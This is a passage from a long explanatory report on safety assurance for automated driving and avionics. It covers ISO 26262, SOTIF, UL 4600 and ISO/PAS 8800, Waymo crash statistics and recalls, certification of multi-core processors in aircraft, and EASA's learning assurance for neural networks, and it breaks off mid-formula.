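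Exemptions can still give regulators evidence that they couldn't get from a prototype. RDW made Tesla report monthly instead of annually, and can investigate or impose measures if the data show a problem. Getting this evidence is more useful than waiting for a general rule while nobody has experience with the technology. The benefit is smaller if only the manufacturer and one authority see the results. After the 787 fires, the NTSB published the faulty assumption and the inadequate test, so other aircraft manufacturers could avoid repeating them. Europe has no equivalent body to examine assisted driving systems, as the Transport Safety Council pointed out in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026).

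## Road vehicles: ISO 26262, SOTIF and machine learning, 2011 to 2026

An exemption can allow a car to have no steering wheel, but a driverless car must still recognise what is on the road. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for safety-related electronics and software, gave little guidance on this when ISO published it in 2011. It covers harm caused by malfunctions, and a neural network can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning in that sense. ISO has since written separate guidance for such failures, but robotaxis were carrying passengers before most of it was ready.

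### Harm without a malfunction

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 begin by listing the ways a system could malfunction and hurt someone. They give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest, and then choose development methods from tables. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reproduce one table in which "graceful degradation" (keeping essential functions running after a fault) is recommended at ASIL A and B and highly recommended at C and D. The only other grade is no recommendation for or against a method. ISO 26262 therefore has no equivalent of the "not recommended" grade that IEC 61508 gives to AI for fault correction. Developers may also use unlisted methods if they explain why those methods are suitable.

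Suppose a camera system has to brake for pedestrians, but in low evening sun its neural network mistakes a person in a pale coat for part of the road. The camera works, the computer executes every instruction correctly, and the software matches its design, so there is no fault of the kind ISO 26262 addresses. The ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with departures from it (ISO, 2022). ISO concedes that one could call the network's weakness a systematic fault, a mistake built into the design, but it put the measures against such weaknesses in a different standard.

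### How much of ISO 26262 applies to machine learning

Salay and colleagues examined how much of the software part of ISO 26262 a developer could apply to a trained model. That part contains 75 techniques, but they reported results only for the 34 that apply to individual software units, because they assumed that programmers would still write the overall architecture and use ML only for components inside it. They sorted the 34 into techniques that worked unchanged, needed adapting or did not apply.

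Testing a component at the limits of its input range works for a neural network as well as for a program. Fault injection also works, since a tester can break a network's connections or change its weights at random. A walk-through, in which colleagues read the code together, would need adapting because nobody can read a network that way. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no meaning for a network.

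About 14 of the 34 techniques (40%) fell into the last group. Many of the highly recommended techniques carried over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where safety depends on them least. The exact count depends on the researchers' judgement, but the pattern is what one would expect from a standard written for people who review code.

Salay and colleagues thought ISO could fix much of this by stating the purpose of each technique instead of its details. A deeper problem was that ISO 26262, like the older standards in other industries, assumes a complete specification, which ML components lack. It may be impossible to specify completely what a pedestrian is, because people also seem to learn such categories partly from examples.

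They therefore suggested requiring conventional programming wherever engineers can fully specify a function, and relaxing the requirement elsewhere. Engineers could still use partial specifications. For instance, if pedestrians are always less than nine feet tall, the system can reject any taller "pedestrian" as a false detection. They also wanted safeguards at high ASILs, such as a second recogniser trained on different data, because they doubted that better training data alone would ever make errors rare enough.

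They advised against end-to-end systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network has no separate components for a reviewer to examine, and retraining it on slightly different data can change its internal structure. They also wanted ISO to broaden its definition of a hazard, which covered only harm from "malfunctioning behaviour". A driver who trusts an assistance system too much may stop watching the road even though nothing has malfunctioned.

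### Was SOTIF written for machine learning?

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) says ISO had begun work in 2016 on harm that occurs without a malfunction. Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards* recounts that ISO first planned the material as Part 14 of ISO 26262, but the subject grew so large that it was delaying the revision of the whole series. ISO published it separately in January 2019 as ISO/PAS 21448, a preliminary kind of standard called a "publicly available specification". It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system whose specification or performance isn't good enough.

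ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2019) was mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, where a human driver has to supervise. Its introduction mentions ML as one example of a function that may misunderstand a situation. Its two worked examples are a camera that keeps a car in its lane and a radar that triggers the brakes, and neither depends on ML. Researchers often describe SOTIF as the industry's answer to ML, which is only partly right. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022), for example, says ISO published the specification to meet a growing need for a safety standard "appropriate for ML".

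Other accounts from the time also suggest that sensors were SOTIF's first concern. In 2017 Salay and colleagues described the forthcoming SOTIF document as about "sensor and perception issues". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) traces it to the idea that a car could violate a safety goal because of its equipment's limits, even if nothing failed. ISO did have ML in mind, since it included an annex on training models off-line. But *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) found that neither ISO 26262 nor the new specification offered a way to ensure the safety of systems with ML components.

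ISO published the full standard, ISO 21448, in June 2022, and it covered ML more fully. ISO extended the scope to every level of driving automation, added a clause on monitoring cars after sale and explicitly included the shortcomings of "artificial intelligence-based algorithms". The document grew from 54 pages to 181. ISO also broadened the definition of a hazard, much as Salay and colleagues had wanted, by replacing "malfunctioning" with "hazardous".

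### Known and unknown scenarios

A developer using SOTIF looks for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. In the pedestrian example, the weakness is that the network recognises pale clothing poorly in glare, and the triggering condition is a low sun behind a person in a pale coat. The developer then sorts driving scenarios into four areas.

| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
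|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Area 1: the car handles the scenario safely | Area 4: the car would handle it safely, but nobody has checked |
| Hazardous | Area 2: engineers can change the system or restrict its use | Area 3: engineers have to search for the scenario |

The developer aims to move scenarios from area 3 to area 2 by discovering them, and from area 2 to area 1 by fixing them. One common scenario can be more dangerous than a thousand rare ones, so counting scenarios is not enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the developer must weigh how often each scenario occurs and how badly it could hurt someone. For area 3, the developer relies on statistical testing to argue that little risk remains.

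In the 2019 version, the reviewer deciding whether to approve a release checks that the tests covered every intended use and every triggering condition the developer had identified. The car must also be able to reach a reasonably safe state when necessary. If testing was sufficient and revealed no behaviour that could cause an accident, the reviewer can recommend acceptance. If testing did reveal such behaviour, the developer may still get conditional acceptance by showing that the risk is not unreasonable. Otherwise the reviewer rejects the release.

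A company that claimed to follow the 2019 specification had to meet only its objectives, and it could use any equivalent method in place of these procedures.

### A car that brakes for a bridge

One of ISO's 2019 examples is a radar system that brakes for obstacles ahead. Tunnels, manhole covers and drinks cans can return echoes like those from an obstacle, and a low steel bridge could too. A car that brakes hard for a bridge may be hit from behind.

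The system brakes when three conditions hold: it is confident enough that an object exists, a collision is likely enough, and the time left is short enough. Raising the first threshold would prevent some false braking, but the car might then ignore a stationary lorry. ISO's example instead limits how hard or how long the car can brake. In a related calculation, ISO treats false braking as hazardous if it lasts more than 340 milliseconds. Braking force in that example builds up by at most 15 metres per second squared every second, so after 0.34 seconds the car has lost at most

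½ × 15 × 0.34² ≈ 0.87 metres per second,

or about 3 km/h, which the driver behind can probably cope with.

The developer then tests the known triggering conditions on a track or in simulation. In ISO's example, the engineers eliminated all of them except a moving drinks can, which they accepted because it would rarely appear in front of a car. Unknown conditions require a long test drive, whose length ISO derives from accident statistics. If a country's 40 million cars each cover 12,000 km a year and have 60,000 rear-end collisions between them in the relevant speed range, there is one collision every 8 million km. If a simulation shows that one in ten false braking events causes a collision, the car may brake falsely at most once every 800,000 km, which is also the basic length of the test.

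This is a useful way to turn "acceptable risk" into a number, but the basic test is weak. A system that brakes falsely once every 800,000 km on average has a 37% (e⁻¹) chance of completing a test drive of that length without a false braking. ISO lets developers multiply the distance by a safety factor, and a factor of three would reduce that chance to 5%. However, ISO also suggests that cautious assumptions elsewhere may make the factor unnecessary. The target is also generous, since a system that only just met it would cause as many rear-end collisions as already happen. To leave drivers no worse off, it would have to prevent at least as many collisions as it caused.

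ISO 21448 leaves other difficult choices to the developer. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for judging the remaining risk but doesn't limit the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Putze and colleagues found that the standard uses the term "hazardous behaviour" to broaden the definition of a hazard but never defines the term, so even the meaning of SOTIF is unclear. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the more basic criticism that the standard still assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before they put a car on the road, much the same assumption that made ISO 26262 hard to apply to ML.

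### UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

The American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories took a different approach in UL 4600, which it published in 2020 for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. UL 4600 lists many topics that the argument should cover, including ML, maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, but doesn't prescribe a design or set a pass mark for safety. An independent assessor checks the argument for gaps.

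In the pedestrian example, the developer might claim that the car avoids people in low sun, and support the claim with test results, details of the training data and evidence that a second sensor works in glare. The developer also has to monitor whether the claim holds in service. This approach suits ML because it doesn't depend on reviewing code, but a safety case can be persuasive and still wrong. For example, a persuasive safety case could have included Boeing's mistaken assumption that a failing 787 battery cell would not affect its neighbours.

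In December 2024 ISO published its first document specifically about AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It concentrates on machine learning and describes the properties an AI system needs for a developer to claim convincingly that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail, or give specific guidance on AI tools that help engineers write software.

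ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

### Why the cars came first

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. At the time, ISO's SOTIF specification was still mainly for cars with a supervising driver, and ISO did not publish ISO/PAS 8800 until four years later.

American law allowed this because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A company declares that a model meets the federal safety standards and can sell it without waiting for approval from NHTSA, the federal regulator. Those standards cover areas such as brakes, lights and crash protection. They don't restrict ML or require a company to follow ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or UL 4600. If a vehicle turns out to have a safety defect, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. States can set further conditions, and California requires permits for driverless cars.

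The ISO standards have more force in Europe, where an authority must approve each type of car before it can be sold. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448, and German rules accept compliance with that standard as proof that a safety assessment is up to date, according to Putze and colleagues.

In the United States, Waymo decides when its software is ready. It tests each new version against its own acceptance criteria and explains its reasoning in a safety case. A company can therefore improve its cars quickly, and passengers and other road users depend heavily on its judgement until there is enough crash data to check it.

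### Crash data from driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
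| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The smallest reduction, 48%, was in rear-end crashes that caused injuries.

The injury comparison adjusts for crashes that people don't report to the police, which Waymo puts at 32%. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%, so the adjustment doesn't explain the result. It is harder to judge how much of the difference comes from comparing Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones. Alert, sober drivers would be a tougher comparison, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

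The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, published its own analysis, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, which left 64 crashes. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own.

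IIHS's results varied by city. It found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different things, and Waymo also adjusts its comparison for the busier parts of the city where its cars tend to drive. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

These findings apply only to Waymo. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo disclosed its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

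Waymo also doesn't yet claim a reduction in deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough to show one. Its comparison leaves out freeways because it has too few miles on them, and its main cities get very little snow.

### Recalls

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some had driven past ramp closures into freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after more such incidents, and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide. It then issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recalls are large because a software fault can affect every car that runs the software.

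One of the November recalls was for cars that might enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries but was still working on a fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall came after a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November.

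In SOTIF terms, the June recall showed that closed freeway lanes were a known hazardous scenario, but five months later Waymo still hadn't made it safe. Something similar may have happened with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, yet most of the violations that NHTSA is investigating came after the update. Claims Journal reports that federal investigators are examining a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

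Waymo's cars can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still make mistakes that few humans would. Passing a stopped school bus usually injures nobody, so cars with this fault could put children at risk many times before the crash rate visibly changed.

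## Multi-core processors in aircraft, 2014 to 2026

Multi-core processors are much more ordinary than neural networks, but they caused years of difficulty in aviation. A multi-core processor is a chip with two or more cores, which can each run a program at the same time. IBM introduced the first one in 2001, according to *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193* (Sharp, Standish and colleagues, 2026). Twenty years later, a regulator certified the first publicly named avionics computer to use several cores at the highest level. The programs on such a chip can be conventional, with every line traced to a requirement. But the cores share parts of the chip and delay one another, so it is hard to know how long each program will take.

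### How one core delays another

Most safety-critical avionics programs have deadlines. In some systems, missing a single deadline counts as a failure and may be catastrophic (Mutuel, Jean and colleagues, 2017, *Assurance of Multicore Processors in Airborne Systems*, a report by Thales for the FAA). Engineers therefore need to know each program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on the aircraft's hardware. Designers of phones and laptops usually care more about average execution time.

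On a single-core chip, the operating system can give each program a fixed time slot during which no other program runs. On a multi-core chip, programs on the other cores keep running during that slot. All these programs may share the main memory, the connections to it and a cache, which is a small, fast store for frequently used data. If two cores try to use the same part at once, one has to wait, which engineers call interference.

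Here is an invented example. A flight control task has a slot of 10 ms and needs 6 ms when it runs alone. It spends 4 ms calculating and 2 ms waiting for data from memory. A second core then starts copying a large map and saturates the memory, so each of the task's requests takes four times as long. The task now needs

4 + 4 × 2 = 12 ms.

The task would still produce the right answer, but 2 ms after its slot ends. It would finish on time only if memory requests took no more than three times as long as normal. A test with the second core idle would not reveal the problem, because the task would always finish with 4 ms to spare.

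Real slowdowns can be much larger. Sullivan, Manley and colleagues (2024), in *Per-Bank Bandwidth Regulation of Shared Last-Level Cache for Real-Time Systems*, gave a task its own core and its own part of the cache, then ran programs on the other cores that flooded one of the cache's banks, the sections that handle requests separately. When the task used the same bank, it ran up to 8.7 times slower on a Raspberry Pi 4 and up to 3.5 times slower on a BeagleV Ahead, another small computer. When it used a different bank, it didn't slow down. Giving each program its own part of the cache therefore isn't enough to prevent slowdowns, because programs can still compete for the same bank.

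Sullivan and colleagues took their test program from an earlier study of deliberate attacks on shared caches, and the task they slowed did little except fetch data. Ordinary avionics software would probably slow down less, but a developer has to allow for the worst case unless there is a good reason to rule it out. *Measuring the Impact of Interference Channels on Multicore Avionics* (VanderLeest and Thompson, 2020) cites an attack on a shared cache that slowed a program 300-fold. On one customer's eight-core computer, a test program that put a heavy load on the cache stalled the entire operating system until the testers stopped it.

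Interference can also cancel out the benefit of the extra cores. If it can double the worst-case time of every program on a two-core chip, engineers can rely on each core for only half as much work, and on the whole chip for no more than a single core would do alone. This matters little to a chip manufacturer, because the average speed may still be far higher. Mutuel and colleagues observe that chip manufacturers regard interference as a performance bottleneck, while avionics manufacturers have to treat it as a malfunction.

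### Why manufacturers wanted multi-core chips anyway

Chip manufacturers used to make processors faster mainly by raising their clock speed, which reached about 2 GHz soon after 2000. Heat then limited further increases, so manufacturers added cores instead, and few chips today exceed 4 or 5 GHz. Aviation buys too few processors to change what manufacturers make. In 2016, regulators expected many single-core processors to become obsolete, and by 2020 the trade press was reporting a shortage of them.

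Avionics companies also wanted to run more functions on fewer, lighter computers. In a June presentation, Thales (2024) wrote that its single-core designs had reached their limits. Its hardware already contained multi-core chips, and using the extra cores had become "mandatory".

How long a chip would stay on sale also mattered, since companies support avionics for decades. Partly for this reason, Collins Aerospace switched from its first choice, the P3041 chip, to the newer T2080, according to *Civil Certification of Multi-core Processing Systems in Commercial Avionics* (Radack, Tiedeman and Parkinson, 2018).

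### Did regulators allow only one active core?

A manufacturer that could buy only multi-core chips could still switch off every core but one. Some people in the industry believe this was once compulsory. The training company AFuzion writes in *CAST-32A and AC 20-193 for Avionics Multi-Core Processing* that "multiple active cores were not allowed" before regulators published the position paper CAST-32A in 2016.

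The software standards contained no such rule. CAST's *Multi-core Processors* (2016), the paper AFuzion refers to, explains that DO-178B and DO-178C deal only with software on single-core processors. Neither standard requires developers to show that programs running together on several cores will all have enough time. Regulators could hardly approve a flight control computer without this evidence, so they asked for it project by project.

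Both agencies described their practice to Avionics International for *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year* (2020). EASA said it had addressed multi-core processors through a Certification Review Item, its counterpart to an FAA issue paper, since their first use in an aircraft or engine. The FAA said the two agencies had applied a common position since January 2016, ten months before CAST-32A, and that it had approved equipment with multi-core processors "in multiple applications". CAST also presented CAST-32A as a way to communicate approaches that authorities had already accepted in projects.

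AFuzion is therefore wrong about the rules, but its claim may be close to what most companies did. Equipment can contain a multi-core processor and use only one core. Mutuel and colleagues reported that the industry was cautiously choosing chips with no more than two cores, and EASA said in 2020 that most companies enabled only some of their cores. EASA keeps its review items confidential. It would not reveal when it wrote the general one for multi-core processors, because the date might identify the project that prompted it. So outsiders cannot tell which aircraft first flew with two independent cores running.

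Using one core was simpler. The developer followed the ordinary guidance and showed that the inactive cores could not disturb the active one. CAST also exempted cores that run in lock-step, executing the same program on the same data so that the system can compare their results. If interference delayed one core, the system would detect the delay when it compared the results. But neither arrangement provides the extra computing power that multi-core chips offer.

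### From position paper to official guidance

Regulators relied heavily on manufacturers to work out what to ask for. Thales did an early study for EASA and later wrote two reports for the FAA. In 2008, the chip manufacturer NXP founded an industry working group, which met both agencies before either had published definitive guidance. Thales' *Successful Multi-Core For Avionics working group meeting with authorities* describes the authorities as "clearly looking for direction from industry". This was sensible because the manufacturers knew the chips best, but they had a commercial interest in getting them approved.

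| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | CAST-32 | Regulators' position paper, limited to two active cores |
| November 2016 | CAST-32A | Revised position paper for two or more active cores |
| January 2022 | AMC 20-193 | EASA's acceptable means of compliance |
| January 2024 | AC 20-193 | The FAA's acceptable means of compliance |

CAST, the group that had earlier written about object-oriented software, could not make policy. CAST-32A stated on every page that it was not official policy or guidance, yet companies used it for years as the best available statement of what regulators wanted.

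EASA explains in its *Explanatory Note to Decision 2022/001/R* (2022) that it turned the material into formal guidance because of "positive experience" in certification projects. EASA received 229 comments on the package, which also covered lightning and strong radio fields, and nobody disagreed with the proposals. In early 2020, EASA and the FAA planned to publish their guidance that year, but EASA was more than a year late and the FAA more than three years late.

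Following either document is voluntary, as with the guidance on DO-178C, and EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) sets the same conditions for alternatives. However, Sharp and colleagues call AMC 20-193 the de facto means of compliance in civil aviation.

### What a developer has to show

The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) is nearly identical to the European document. It applies when at least two cores are active and the chip or any program on it is at level A, B or C. Developers start by identifying the chip and its software in their plans and fixing the configuration. The configuration includes which cores run and at what speed, how they share the cache, and whether the chip may slow down or switch off a core to save power.

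The developer then looks for interference channels, which the FAA defines as any "platform property that may cause interference between software applications or tasks". Shared memory is an obvious one. VanderLeest and Thompson describe a less obvious one that involves private caches. Each core often has a small cache of its own, and two of these may hold copies of the same data. If one core changes its copy, the chip has to check the other cache and mark the old copy as invalid, which can delay the second core.

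Developers can ignore a channel if they show that it cannot affect their software. Otherwise they must reduce or limit the interference and verify that the measure works. In the invented example, they could schedule the map copying for another time or lengthen the flight control task's slot to 13 ms. They could also cap the second core's memory requests so that the task's own requests never take more than 2.5 times as long as normal. The task would then need at most 4 + 2.5 × 2 = 9 ms.

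Caps can greatly slow the programs they restrict. Sullivan and colleagues cite a software method that held a protected task's slowdown to 10% but slowed the programs on the other cores by up to 300 times. They designed hardware that caps requests to each cache bank separately, so a program waits only when it has used up its allowance for a particular bank. In tests on a simulated chip, the capped programs ran up to 3.66 times faster than under a single cap for the whole cache. To benefit, an avionics company would need a chip with this hardware built in.

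The developer must also show that every program still works and finishes on time when all the software is running. How much testing this takes depends on whether the chip and its operating system provide what the FAA calls robust partitioning. Under robust partitioning, no program can corrupt another's data, take more than its share of the chip's resources or exceed its allotted time, however busy the other cores are. If the developer demonstrates this, it can test each program and measure its worst-case time separately. Otherwise, it must test any programs still exposed to interference while all the software is running, and changing one of them could mean retesting the others.

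At levels A and B, the developer also has to check that the programs' combined demands don't exceed what the chip can supply, and provide a way to detect and contain failures inside it. The FAA suggests a "safety net" outside the processor, similar to the run-time monitor. The requirements are lighter at level C. If the programs don't need robust partitioning, the developer may skip the interference analysis but must then test all the programs together.

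The FAA sets no maximum slowdown and prescribes no method of measuring one. Jean, Mutuel and Soulat (2020), researchers at Thales, had argued in *Assurance of Multicore Processors* that companies should be able to propose and defend their own methods with very few restrictions. This freedom suits a field where every chip is different, but it leaves much to the individual assessor's judgement. Sharp and colleagues wrote their paper partly to help assessors and companies interpret the objectives in the same way.

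### How far to trust the measurements

VanderLeest and Thompson work for Rapita Systems, which sells tools for measuring interference. Their method uses small programs that put a very heavy load on one shared part of the chip.

1. Run one of these programs alone and record how long it takes.
2. Run copies on the other cores as well. If the first program doesn't slow down or become less predictable, the channel probably doesn't matter.
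3. Record which shared parts of the chip the real avionics software uses, and how heavily.
4. Run the avionics software while the load programs compete with it for those parts, and record its longest time.

They call the result an upper bound on the worst-case time, since no real application would cause more interference than the load programs. This is true only if the load programs are as disruptive as possible, which is hard to ensure. *The Importance of Worst-Case Memory Contention Analysis for Heterogeneous SoCs* (2023) reports that the most disruptive pattern of memory requests varies from chip to chip. Researchers usually assume it is continuous reading without a cache, but in one case the actual interference was more than nine times what this assumption implied.

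It is also unclear how to combine the results for different channels. Suppose one channel adds 5% to a program's running time and another adds 7%. VanderLeest and Thompson would allow 7% if the two channels were entirely independent. If the channels shared a connection, the right figure might be 12%, or more if competing requests caused errors and retries.

A developer also can't prove that its list of channels is complete. Processors can have undocumented features, and manufacturers don't always share the details of their designs. The counters built into chips to record activity are mainly debugging aids and often count incorrectly, so testers have to check the counters too. VanderLeest and Thompson acknowledge that completeness depends on "human wisdom and peer review". The worst-case time that a regulator accepts for a multi-core system is therefore a carefully tested estimate, and its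 quality depends on how well the engineers understand the chip.

### What the guidance leaves out

The FAA's circular doesn't cover simultaneous multithreading, in which a single core runs two or more streams of instructions at once. The streams compete even for the core's own calculating circuits, so one can delay another in more ways. The FAA says regulators and industry don't yet know enough about the feature to write guidance. CAST had also left it out in 2016 for the same types of software. In 2018, Collins Aerospace nevertheless listed it among the T2080's advantages, though Radack and colleagues don't say whether the company switched it on.

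The FAA also assumes that each program stays on the core it is given at start-up. Many operating systems for ordinary computers move programs to whichever core is free, which makes good use of the chip but creates more cases to test. Four programs can occupy four cores, one on each, in 24 ways, and the interference may differ in each. The FAA suggests that developers could instead switch between a few arrangements they have already checked.

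The guidance omits multithreading and moving programs between cores but does not ban them. A company that proposes either has to explain how the system will remain deterministic, and it has no accepted method to follow. *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) is one attempt to extend the guidance to chips that combine ordinary cores with specialised hardware accelerators.

### The first certified systems

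In March 2021 Transport Canada certified the PU-3000, a computer made by CMC Electronics of Montreal, at level A. Aviation Today (2021) called it the first avionics computer with multi-core processors to reach that level. The approval was for use as a flight director, which shows pilots how to steer to follow the planned path. CMC said it had supplied evidence for all of CAST-32A's requirements, and that the FAA and EASA had accepted the Canadian approval. Green Hills Software's *CMC Electronics* names the PU-3000 and a CMC cockpit display, the MFD-3068, as the first two multi-core systems certified to both DO-178C and CAST-32A. Green Hills supplied the operating system for both. Claims to be first are hard to check because of the secrecy around earlier approvals.

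CMC had begun exploring multi-core computers in 2012 and was cautious with its first one. It ran the operating system and some supporting software, such as the computer's health monitor, across several cores. CMC had written or configured this software itself, so it could control how the cores interfered with one another. It then analysed every interference channel it had identified. The operating system allocates each application a share of access to the chip's common resources and monitors its use, so that a busy program cannot make another miss its deadline.

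This was a sensible way to get a first approval, but it used only part of the chip's capability. CMC described the project as a way to gain experience with interference and to introduce regulators to the technology. The first customer, L3Harris, bought the computer to replace older equipment on a jet it didn't name. CMC hoped that flight hours on this jet would give it the confidence to use the cores more heavily later.

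Collins Aerospace had a more ambitious plan, which was to run programs of every level from A to E on all the cores of one chip. Its engineers analysed the chip's configuration, interference channels, partitioning, shared memory and known design faults. They also tested the software under more interference than it would meet in normal operation, and based each program's time allotment on the longest times they measured. A cockpit display that Collins built around the T2080 was in the last stage of FAA review in February 2020.

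In 2020, neither EASA nor the FAA could or would disclose how many multi-core systems they had certified or which aircraft carried them, so nobody outside the industry can calculate how often these systems have failed in service. Some regulators remain wary. Sharp and colleagues report that British military aviation still regards safety-critical multi-core processors as "novel", and its regulator expects a separate review item for each design change that involves them.

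## Machine learning in aircraft: European and American guidance, 2018 to 2026

Aviation's software standards depend on engineers being able to trace every line of a program to a requirement, which they cannot do with the parameters of a neural network. EASA formed a task force on artificial intelligence in October 2018, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), and has since developed a substitute called learning assurance. The FAA took up the subject a few years later and has preferred to learn from individual products. By early December 2026 neither authority had finished its rules for machine learning, and the industry standard that both were helping to write was still a draft.

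### The missing trace

EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards body, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), is a "statement of concerns" about whether existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware are compatible with machine learning. The committee concluded that these standards were not enough on their own.

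According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), people cannot directly understand the design of a trained model, and the details the machine learns do not trace directly to the function's purpose.

Suppose a system is required to report any aircraft on a converging course within 3 km. One of the network's million parameters might be 0.0183, and nobody can say which part of the requirement it serves or what would go wrong if it were 0.0190. A developer could link the requirement to all million parameters, but a reviewer would learn nothing from that.

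A frozen network is deterministic, but Monzon Diaz of Airbus Defence and Space explains in *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* that engineers still cannot predict its output for an input they haven't tried, and that a small change in the input can produce a very different output.

### Learning assurance

EASA worked out its response with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software based on machine learning. In their first project, from July 2019 to March 2020, they studied a neural network that uses a camera to guide a landing aircraft. In the second, which ended in May 2021, they studied one that detects other aircraft. As with multi-core processors, the regulator learned from a company that wanted approval for its products.

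EASA defines learning assurance as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The result must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and handle new and slightly disturbed inputs. A conventional program that miscalculates another aircraft's speed, even rarely, has a bug, but a network that misses one aircraft in 100 can still comply if its specified level of performance allows that many misses.

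Engineers usually draw software development as a V, down from the requirements to the code and back up through the tests. EASA and Daedalean added a second V for data and training, which makes a W. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps, illustrated here with an invented camera system that warns pilots of small aircraft.

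1. The team writes requirements and defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The camera might have to detect 98% of aircraft between 500 metres and 3 km away, in daylight.
2. It collects and labels images that cover those conditions, and divides them into sets for training, validation and testing.
3. It chooses which types of network to try and how to measure success, and sets up the computers for training.
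4. It trains the candidates, compares them on the validation images and picks the best.
5. It runs the chosen network on the test images, which have played no part so far. It studies the failures, estimates how the network will perform on new images, and passes the results to the engineers who assess the safety of the aircraft.
6. It converts the network to run on the aircraft's own computer.
7. It checks the converted network's running time, memory use and accuracy.
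8. Finally, an independent check establishes that the data matched the requirements and that the team used them properly throughout.

The data can be harder to get right than the training. If the operational design domain has five kinds of light, four kinds of background and six ranges of distance, there are 120 combinations. A team might have 60,000 images, enough for 500 of each combination, and still have none of a distant aircraft over snow in low sun, because it never encountered one on its test flights.

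The conversion can also introduce errors. Developers often train a network with 32-bit numbers on powerful machines, while the onboard computer may store numbers in 8 bits. Suppose the network gives each possible aircraft a score between 0 and 1, and the system reports anything above 0.5. If the onboard computer can only store scores in steps of 1/128, a score of 0.503 becomes 0.5 and the aircraft disappears from the display. EASA therefore expects developers to document each conversion and show that it doesn't make the network worse, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. A manufacturer that later changes the computer must work out which checks to repeat.

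Learning assurance restores part of the trace. After an incident, investigators should be able to establish which images, settings and training run produced the network on board, but they still couldn't identify the part of the network that was supposed to recognise an aircraft over snow. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also finds that EASA gives limited guidance on traceability and on defining operational domains. The limited guidance on domains is particularly important because every later step relies on the domain's definition.

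### What a bound on errors is worth

EASA asks developers for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which are limits on how often the network will be wrong on inputs it has never seen. A standard formula from statistics shows what this involves. Suppose a developer measures the error rates of M candidate networks on n images, none of which influenced the candidates. If the images are independent and come from the same conditions as those in service, then with probability 1 − δ every candidate's true error rate is at most

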